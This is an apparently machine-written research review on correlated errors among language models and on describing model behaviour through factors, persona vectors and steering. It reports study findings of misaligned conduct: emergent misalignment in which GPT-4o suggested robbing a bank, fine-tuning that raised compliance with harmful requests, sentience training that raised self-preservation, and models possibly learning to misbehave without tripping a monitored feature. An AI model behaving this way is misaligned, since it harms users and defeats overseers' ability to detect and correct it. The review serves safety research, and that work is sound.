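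Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will choose the same wrong answer 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. Tempting answers could therefore account for much of the difference between 33% and 60%.

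Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They asked 38 models each question five times, on ten benchmarks that include GPQA-Diamond. Five answers from one model and five from another make 25 pairings. Their measure is

shared-error rate = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

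Suppose the right answer is A, the first model answers B, B, B, C and A, and the second answers B, B, D, A and A. Of the 25 possible pairings of their answers, 3 × 2 = 6 have the same wrong answer. Both models are right in 2 pairings, which leaves 23 with at least one error, so the rate is 6/23, or 26%. Kim and colleagues' measure uses only the 12 pairings in which both models are wrong, so it would give 6/12, or 50%.

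The next step is to estimate the rate that chance would produce. If the models' error rates are p and q, the expected rate is

pq / (p + q − pq) × h

The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. The last term, h, is the probability that two wrong answers match, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the other 36 models' answers to the same questions. In the example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, so the fraction is 0.52. If the other models' wrong answers match a third of the time, the rate expected by chance is 17%, and this pair shares more errors than expected. If B is so tempting that they match 60% of the time, the expected rate is 31%, and the pair shares fewer errors than expected.

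The corrected measure is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), which gives 0.11 in the first case and −0.08 in the second. The study pools counts across all of a benchmark's questions before making the correction. The study's four example pairs had uncorrected rates from 0.02 to 0.47 on GPQA-Diamond.

The corrected figure shows whether two models are unusually alike. Someone who plans to combine their answers by vote also needs the uncorrected figure, because shared errors harm the vote just as much when they come from a misleading question as when they come from a shared flaw in training.

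### Accuracy and writing patterns as predictors

Kim and colleagues used regression to relate agreement between two models to the characteristics of the pair. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both erred. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the predicted rate was 74%. Sharing a developer added 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared base architecture added 8. Models of similar size also agreed more.

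More accurate models may share more errors even if they don't reason more alike. A strong model's few errors occur mostly on hard questions, which may have more tempting wrong answers, while a weak model makes many careless errors on easy questions. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two strong models would both choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

The link between accuracy and agreement also depends on how agreement is measured. When Kim and colleagues counted all questions that at least one model got wrong, similar accuracy predicted agreement on Hugging Face, but higher accuracy by itself no longer did. Pairs of strong models and pairs of weak models were both about 2 points more likely to agree than an average pair. Weak models are more often wrong at the same time, which offsets their lower agreement when both are wrong. On Helm, strong pairs still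 shared more errors than weak ones.

Tieman and Markou looked for a predictor in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's:

distance = (size together − smaller size) / larger size

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 170 bytes together, their distance is (170 − 100)/120, or 0.58. Texts that share more patterns have a lower distance. To isolate the effect of character order, Tieman and Markou also shuffled each text's bytes, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts' distances.

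Model pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer errors. With capability and similarity of meaning held fixed, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks and was −0.340 on GPQA-Diamond. Averaged over the benchmarks, the corrected measure of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text to 0.086 among those with the least similar text. With capability held fixed, similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing about shared errors.

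A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the controls. The result also depends on the shuffling correction, since without it a larger distance went with slightly more shared error. The method is still practical because a buyer can apply it to any two models without access to their weights or training data. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more accurate.

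### Whether a shared developer matters

Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors when they are accurate and when they come from the same developer. Ross and colleagues found only the link with accuracy. In their regressions, a pair's average capability strongly predicted the correlation between the two models' residuals, whether they measured capability by MMLU-Pro (t = 4.88) or by Arena rating (t = 3.94). A shared developer was not a significant predictor in either regression (p = 0.28 and 0.39).

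Kim and colleagues also ran a test more like the market study, in which they asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted human ratings, and correlated the residuals. The table lists the estimated effects of a shared developer. The first two effects are differences in agreement rates and the third is a difference in correlations, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

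| Data | Pairs of models | Effect of a shared developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 60,726 | 0.066 (0.060 to 0.072) |
| Helm | 2,485 | 0.022 (0.013 to 0.031) |
| Résumés | 190 | 0.021 (−0.003 to 0.046) |
| Market scenarios | 21 | not significant |

The market study's sample is small enough to explain why it found no developer effect. Its appendix lists eight models, two from each of four developers, but the analysis used seven. Whichever model Ross and colleagues left out, only three of the 21 pairs of models shared a developer. If their data were as noisy as the résumé data, the standard error would be roughly 0.04, about three times as large as in the résumé study, and an effect of 0.02 would be practically impossible to detect.

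The study's 21 pairs also provide less information than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. In Tieman and Markou's data, differences between individual models accounted for 61–85% of the variation in shared error. If that share were 70% in the market study, an average over its pairs would be only as precise as one over about five independent pairs. This makes the capability result less certain too. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues describe a correction for the overlap, although it matters less with hundreds of models.

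The choice of measure also matters. When Kim and colleagues correlated the résumé ratings themselves, without subtracting the human ratings, the effect of a shared developer rose to 0.034 and became clearly significant, even though the task and models were the same. This correlation reflects shared good judgment as well as shared error.

Subtracting human ratings can make models' errors look correlated when they aren't, because the same human error enters every model's residual. If the human rates one résumé too low, every model's residual for it will be too high. If the human's errors are independent of the models' errors and have the same variance, two models with unrelated errors will have a residual correlation of 0.5. More accurate models have less error of their own, so the human's errors make up more of their residuals and the correlation rises. Part of the link between accuracy and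 shared error in the résumé test could therefore come from the human ratings.

The market study's residuals aren't necessarily errors either. Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to the price gap, so a sensible response to the analysts' views stays in the residual. Capable models may have correlated residuals because they all use those views. Weak models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. The models listed range from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so such differences could be large.

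We can't tell whether the task matters too, because nobody has applied the same measure to both exams and trading with enough pairs from each developer. Tieman and Markou have 703 pairs and a better measure, but they use capability only as a control and report no estimate of the developer effect. For now, the market study gives little reason to doubt the developer effect that Kim and colleagues found on the leaderboards. But on Helm the effect is small compared with the 60% agreement between models from different developers, so a buyer who switches developers should expect most of the shared error to remain.

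### Pricing the risk of a shared foundation model

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that many firms adapt to their own purposes. If several investment firms fine-tune the same one, they may all lose money when it is wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, proposes to measure this risk by extending the capital asset pricing model, a theory that divides an investment's variance into two parts:

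variance = beta² × market variance + individual variance

Investors can diversify away the individual part, so the theory predicts that they earn extra return only for bearing market risk. In Zhang's extension, the best strategy that anyone could build from a given foundation model takes the place of the market. Risk from the shared model should earn a return, while risk that a firm adds through poor fine-tuning should not. Efficient strategies would lie on what Zhang calls the Pretrained Market Line:

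expected return = riskless return + slope × volatility

The slope is the highest return per unit of risk, above the riskless rate, that the foundation model can provide.

To estimate the two kinds of risk, Zhang reruns the trading strategy many times, switching off random parts of a fine-tuned network each time. The variance between these runs measures how much the results depend on the network's exact parameters. Zhang subtracts this variance from the strategy's total variance and regresses returns on the volatility that remains. For example, if the strategy's volatility is 10% and the volatility between runs is 6%, the remainder is √(10² − 6²), or 8%.

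The paper is inconsistent about which part is shared. Its abstract attributes the variation between runs to the foundation model, which would make the shared risk 6% in this example. The estimation procedure instead attributes that variation to the firm, removes it, and treats the other 8% as shared. Until Zhang resolves this, we can't use the estimates to determine how much risk comes from the foundation model.

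Zhang tested the method on American stocks and cryptocurrencies from January 2023 to January 2025, using five pretrained models that forecast price series and five conventional ones. The line explained 72–86% of the variation in returns for strategies based on each pretrained model, but 17–47% for the conventional models. Zhang takes this as evidence that the pretrained models expose their users to a common risk.

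The strategies for each model differed mainly in trading rules, such as how strong a signal had to be before the program traded. If one rule trades half as much as another on the same signals, it will have about half the return above the riskless rate and half the volatility, so both will lie on the same line through the riskless rate. The close fit therefore doesn't show that separately fine-tuned strategies lose money on the same days. To show that, researchers would need to fine-tune several strategies from the same foundation model and several from different ones, then compare the correlations between their returns after removing the market's influence. The tests also covered only single-asset simulations and no language models, so they don't measure how much risk firms share when their trading agents use the same language model.

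### Judging and voting

Developers often grade one model's answers against those of another model, the judge. The judge then marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer differs. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and grades two models. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time, so the judge marks 60% of those wrong answers as correct.

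| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and the judge are right | 65 | 78 |
| Only the model is right | 5 | 12 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 8 |
| True score | 70 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 65 + 0.6 × 15 = 74 | 78 + 0.6 × 8 = 82.8 |

The judge shrinks a 20-point gap to about 9 points. If the weaker model came from the same developer as the judge and matched the judge's wrong answers 90% of the time, its score would rise to 78.5. On both leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers, since the size of the error differs between combinations.

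Shared errors also limit the accuracy of majority votes. Suppose every model gets the same 10% of a set of yes/no questions wrong because the wrong answer is plausible. On the rest, each model errs independently one time in nine, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A majority vote among 21 such models will be right about 90% of the time, and adding more models can't raise it above 90%. If the models were still 80% accurate but all their errors were independent, the vote would be right 99.9% of the time.

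Unanimous votes can be especially misleading. With three of these models, about 14% of unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 1.5% if all their errors were independent.

In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe their investment system, in which 21 agents propose portfolios by different methods, then review and vote on each other's proposals. They warn that if all the agents use the same language model, shared errors could turn this apparent diversity into "a single hidden bet", but they did not measure how correlated the errors were. The portfolios come from different mathematical methods, which limits the problem, but shared errors could still affect the agents' reviews and votes. Ang and colleagues suggest running the system again with a different family of models for each group of methods. Comparing the two sets of votes would show whether the agents'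 agreement depends on the model they share.

A mixture of models is not always better than the most accurate one. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and randomly assigned models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms ranked applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, Kim and colleagues compared the hires with human ratings of the applicants. Among the markets that used language models, firms did best with each developer's newest model, even though these models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones.

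## Whether model behaviour can be treated as a set of factor exposures

Models that make the same mistakes may have other tendencies in common too. If a few common tendencies governed most of what models do, an analyst could describe a model's behaviour much as an investor describes a portfolio's returns:

behaviour = constant + (exposure × factor), summed over a few factors, + residual

The behaviour might be how often a model refuses harmful requests, flatters its user or asks before acting. Each behaviour has its own exposures to the factors, as a portfolio does in finance. The levels of the factors differ between models, whereas in finance they change from day to day.

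Describing model behaviour as a set of factor exposures has to meet four requirements. A few factors must predict behaviour that the analyst left out when estimating them. The exposures must stay roughly the same across prompts, tasks and generations of models. The residuals must be small and uncorrelated with one another, because correlated residuals suggest a missing factor. Finally, changing a factor must change every behaviour exposed to it by the predicted amount.

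Factors that predict well can still fail when someone intervenes. Suppose that, across many models, politeness and refusal of harmful requests follow

politeness = 50 + 20 × f

refusal = 60 + 10 × f

where f is the amount of training in good conduct that a model has had. A new model has a politeness of 90, so f must be 2, and the analyst correctly predicts a refusal score of 80. A user then tells the model to be curt, and its politeness falls to 50. If the instruction had lowered f, refusal would have fallen to 60. It stays at 80, because the instruction changed politeness directly.

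*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) turned this idea into a test. If a treatment works only through a common factor, its effect on each measurement, divided by that measurement's exposure, must be the same for all measurements. In the example, this ratio is −40/20 = −2 for politeness and 0/10 = 0 for refusal, so the instruction did not work through f alone. The same rule applies, even without an experiment, to any variable that is related to the measurements only through the factor. The study applied the test to data linking answers on a life satisfaction questionnaire to later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying satisfaction that accounts for the link.

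### Differences between models and mechanisms within one

When discussing factors, people often confuse the claim that models differ along a few dimensions with the claim that a single model contains mechanisms that correspond to those dimensions.

Psychologists have long argued over the same distinction. *Network Psychometrics* (2016), citing Borsboom and colleagues among others, describes the central question as whether a factor such as general intelligence or extraversion is a property of individuals that exists independently of the researcher's statistics. If so, it should cause people's answers; otherwise it may only summarise how people differ.

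Typing shows why comparisons between people can't settle this. Fast typists usually make fewer errors than slow ones because practice improves both speed and accuracy, so a single factor, practice, describes the differences between typists well. But any one typist who speeds up will make more errors. Testing more people wouldn't reveal this, because the change happens within one person.

The same can happen with models. Suppose every developer splits its budget evenly between translation and vision, and the two abilities use separate parts of the network. Models from rich developers will be better at both, so one factor will describe the differences between models perfectly. Yet no model contains anything that corresponds to this factor, and adding translation data will improve only translation. Conversely, a mechanism that is equally strong in every model won't show up as a factor, because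 it produces no differences between them.

### One underlying ability or many

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's post on Claudiness, applies this distinction to the general factor in benchmark scores. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

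The best evidence for a single ability comes from the early growth of language models. Models trained to predict the next token of largely uncurated web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks. If every ability took separate work, we would not expect models to have improved so much at tasks nobody had trained them for.

The case for many abilities is partly that developers spend heavily on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, although Burnham notes that training on these could still generalise well. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, shows that a system can have one ability without the rest. Claudiness, the relative strength of Claude models at acting as agents, is also weak evidence for many abilities, because if one ability caused all the scores, the gaps between developers' models should be in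 proportion to each benchmark's exposure to it.

An intermediate possibility is that separate abilities help one another during training, for example if practice at programming improves mathematical reasoning. This would produce a general factor without a single underlying ability, and work on one skill would still improve others.

Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. A high correlation would be evidence for a single ability. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual, though, because they don't know what developers trained their models on. Tests on which the top models do badly also attract more attention, which would make low correlations seem more common than they are. The visual-pattern test that Haznitrama and colleagues used may be an example, since its results hardly correlated with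 standard benchmarks, but it was the exception in a small study.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on data for a single ability and then run many benchmarks. All scores should rise in proportion to their exposures if they depend on one underlying ability, but only scores on the trained ability should rise if abilities are separate. The answer affects forecasts of progress. If abilities are separate, developers have to pay for each improvement, so broad progress will last only as long as they can keep paying.

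### Factor analysis of agents' habits

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for common factors in how agents work instead of how well they score. They analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. A language model labelled each step the agent took, for example as planning or analysing, and a program counted categories of words. This gave 318 features. They removed the average effects of task and harness, then kept the 79 features that were repeatable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

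Two of the six factors, "planful" and "deliberate", explained 78% of the variance between models in the action features, and the other four explained 71% of the variance in the language features. These percentages apply only to the features kept after selection. Many of the action features also overlap by construction. A model that plans often will usually plan more after evaluating its work and combine planning with other actions more often, and each of these counts as a separate feature.

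The factor names suggest more than the measurements can support. For example, a model counts as "responsible" if it uses words such as "we", "please" and "thanks".

To count as consistent, a feature needed an average correlation of only 0.3 between kinds of task. At that minimum, a model's behaviour on one kind of task predicts 9% of the variation between models on another. An average over k kinds of task is more reliable:

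reliability = 0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

This gives 0.46 for two kinds of task, the fewest a model could have, and 0.84 for all twelve. The factors may therefore describe a model's average behaviour well but predict little about how it behaves on a particular task.

Newer models scored lower on "responsible" (correlation with release date −0.68) and "energetic" (−0.53) and higher on "planful" (0.42). These are changes in the models' levels on the factors, so the exposures could still be stable. Testing whether they are stable would require separate factor analyses of old and new models.

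Zhao and colleagues also conclude that planfulness directly aids success, because the two correlate at 0.38. But newer models plan more and are also more capable in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model plan more would help it succeed. None of the six factors correlated reliably with the models' answers to a human personality questionnaire. Even extraversion and "energetic", which seem to match, correlated at only 0.07.

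### Persona vectors and their side effects

Researchers have to change something inside a model to find out whether a factor corresponds to a mechanism. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors offers a way to do this. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can derive such a vector from a plain-language description of a trait. They have the model answer questions once while showing the trait and once while avoiding it, then subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They can add the resulting steering vector to the model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

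In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), it took four dimensions to capture 70% of the variation among trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The largest dimension, which runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, was similar in all three models. These findings describe directions inside the models, so a vector's effect on behaviour has to be measured separately.

Side effects can be small and predictable. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a vector for nervousness also changed carelessness, a correlated trait, 18% as much as it changed nervousness. But a vector sometimes changes other behaviours more than the one it targets.

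Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination (stating invented facts). They added the hallucination vector during training, so that the model would learn less of the trait itself, and removed it afterwards. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the final hallucination score.

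| Model | Harmful requests, no vector | Harmful requests, strongest vector | Hallucination, strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The vector changed refusal far more than hallucination, while accuracy on MMLU stayed within 2.1 points in each series of tests. A developer who checked only the target trait and MMLU would have missed the change in refusal. That change was helpful here, perhaps because the hallucination examples had weakened refusal and the vector counteracted this. The hallucination scores started near 100%, so even a large internal change may barely affect them. Each result comes from one training run, and no condition used a random vector for comparison.

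When Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure with sycophancy, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. On Qwen2.5-14B, it stayed at 48% on HarmBench and rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. If all safety benchmarks measured a single tendency to refuse, a vector that worked through this tendency would move their scores in the same direction.

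Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested five vectors on one Qwen model, each meant to strengthen a different agent trait. The table shows by how many standard deviations each vector moved three measurements.

| Vector | Avoids asking the user | Other tool calls | Target trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
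| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | −0.52 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user, including the one for deference, which should have done the opposite. Yap concludes that they mainly affect a single tendency to act independently. The vectors point in nearly unrelated directions inside the model, however, so one factor in behaviour can correspond to several different internal changes.

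The conclusion is weaker for the persistence and risk calibration vectors because of how Yap measured autonomy. An agent counts as autonomous if it never asks the user anything, even if it does nothing at all. At five times its normal strength, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls, which counts as complete autonomy on this measure. The persistence and risk calibration vectors did not significantly increase other tool calls, so they may only have disrupted the agent. The other three vectors did increase such calls, which is better evidence of a shared tendency.

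The risk-calibration vector also predicted its trait without controlling the agent's behaviour. Its direction accounted for 79.5% of the variance in whether held-out prompts called for high or low risk, slightly more than the tool-use direction did for its own trait. But only the tool-use vector led the agent to take more action. The risk direction may have captured the wording of the prompts rather than anything that affects the agent's choices.

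### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a case of many behaviours changing together. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave in other areas. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning that produced misalignment. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers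 incoherent. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

The researchers chose the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, so their success at causing it is not independent evidence. The finding that subtracting the features also reduced misalignment in models that fine-tuning had misaligned is more convincing. The activity of the toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. It rose even when only 5% of the training data were bad, before their misalignment test detected anything.

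These results come close to what a factor description requires, but one factor is not enough. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with a feature linked to sarcasm did produce factual errors. Different kinds of bad training data led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of a single feature. Wang and colleagues measured side effects on several kinds of misbehaviour and on coherence, and say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited.

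The basic result holds in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant directions before any bad fine-tuning and compared their effects with those of random directions. This is stronger evidence that the mechanism existed before the fine-tuning than finding the directions only in a misaligned model would be.

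### Changing 24 traits one at a time

Studies of emergent misalignment start with behaviours already known to move together, because the effect was unplanned. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) instead changed 24 traits one at a time and measured all the others. They changed the traits through instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 written answers, and reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use every method on every model. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target trait.

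They then tested ways to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. A value of 1 in the table would mean that the predictor ranked all the side effects correctly.

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
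| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

Side effects are therefore fairly stable between models but depend on the method. This dependence doesn't by itself rule out a small set of factors, because a trait exposed to two factors can rise through either, and the two methods may act through different ones. Weak symmetry doesn't rule out a small set of factors either. If trait A has an exposure of 0.8 to a factor and trait B has an exposure of 0.4, raising A by 1 through that factor raises B by 0.5, while raising B by 1 raises A by 2.

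For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues took 19 of the traits and treated the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as separate individuals. Their factors therefore describe how traits change together when someone alters a model, whereas Zhao and colleagues' factors describe differences between released models. Three factors explained about half of the variance. The first combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a taste for risk. The second contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. The exposures were very similar in all three models, scoring at least 0.92 on a similarity measure where random data rarely exceed 0.58.

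The exposures are stable, but the unexplained half includes effects that matter for safety. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, the largest effect of a benign trait on a harmful one. Self-preservation had an average exposure of no more than 0.07 to any of the three factors, so an analyst who relied on them would have predicted almost no effect.

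Large residuals also appear in much simpler behaviour. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) analysed 74.9 million ratings that ten open models gave to words on 14 scales. After they separated out response bias, an average of 16.9% of the variation was idiosyncratic to a model, and on one scale it was 34%.

Fine-tuning acts somewhat like the market factor in finance, because it shifts many traits whichever one is targeted. Even training on neutral answers changed the models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average side effects across traits had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the base and finished models, as if further training undid part of the earlier training. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before the factor analysis, so this average drift did not create the three factors.

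Some of the side effects may come from the training answers rather than the model. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, perhaps because the examples of cooperation included a lot of compliance. Hunter and colleagues filtered their questions to limit such overlap, but acknowledge that no set of answers shows only one trait. They also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and used one language model to judge all the answers.

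### Objections to the factor description

Any set of factors can be rotated without changing how well it fits the data. Zhao et al. and Hunter et al. both used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated. Another rotation would have given different factors with different names. Every rotation predicts the same scores, so the choice matters only for explanation. Experiments can help in making that choice. If one intervention raises planning alone and another raises analysis alone, it makes sense to treat planning and analysis as separate factors.

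Behaviour also doesn't always change in proportion to a vector's strength. At double strength, Yap's vector for tool use raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools from 38% to 58%. At triple strength, the share fell to 26%, and the agent made about three times as many tool calls as normal, mostly web searches. A linear equation can still approximate small changes well, as it does in finance, but a developer can't use it to predict the effect of a large change and has to test each strength.

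An additive equation also implies that two steering vectors applied together will produce both of their effects. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits on one model, Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both traits fell more than 20 points below their levels when steered alone. All 40 of those pairs combined two traits that the model does not normally show.

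Zeng and colleagues used the maximum strength for both vectors in every pair, so weaker vectors might have combined better. An analyst could add a term to the equation for each pair, but 19 traits would need 171 such terms, and the description would no longer be simple. An exposure measured under one prompt may also not hold under another. Trading agents changed their market exposure when a prompt told them to hold cash.

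Finally, factors may change because developers optimise against them. If a developer trains a model to keep its toxic persona feature inactive, the model might stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave without activating the feature, which would then no longer be a reliable warning sign. Even ordinary training changes how traits relate to one another. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that links between personality traits and self-regulation were stronger and more consistent in instruction-tuned models than in pre-trained ones.

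Investors face the same problem when many people trade on a factor, and they respond by estimating exposures again. AI developers can do this for each new model, including some behaviours they never train on so that they can distinguish a change in the factor from the effect of training on its measurements. Hunter and colleagues found similar exposures in a base model and its finished version, which suggests that some structure survives ordinary post-training. They did not test whether it would survive training aimed at the factors themselves.
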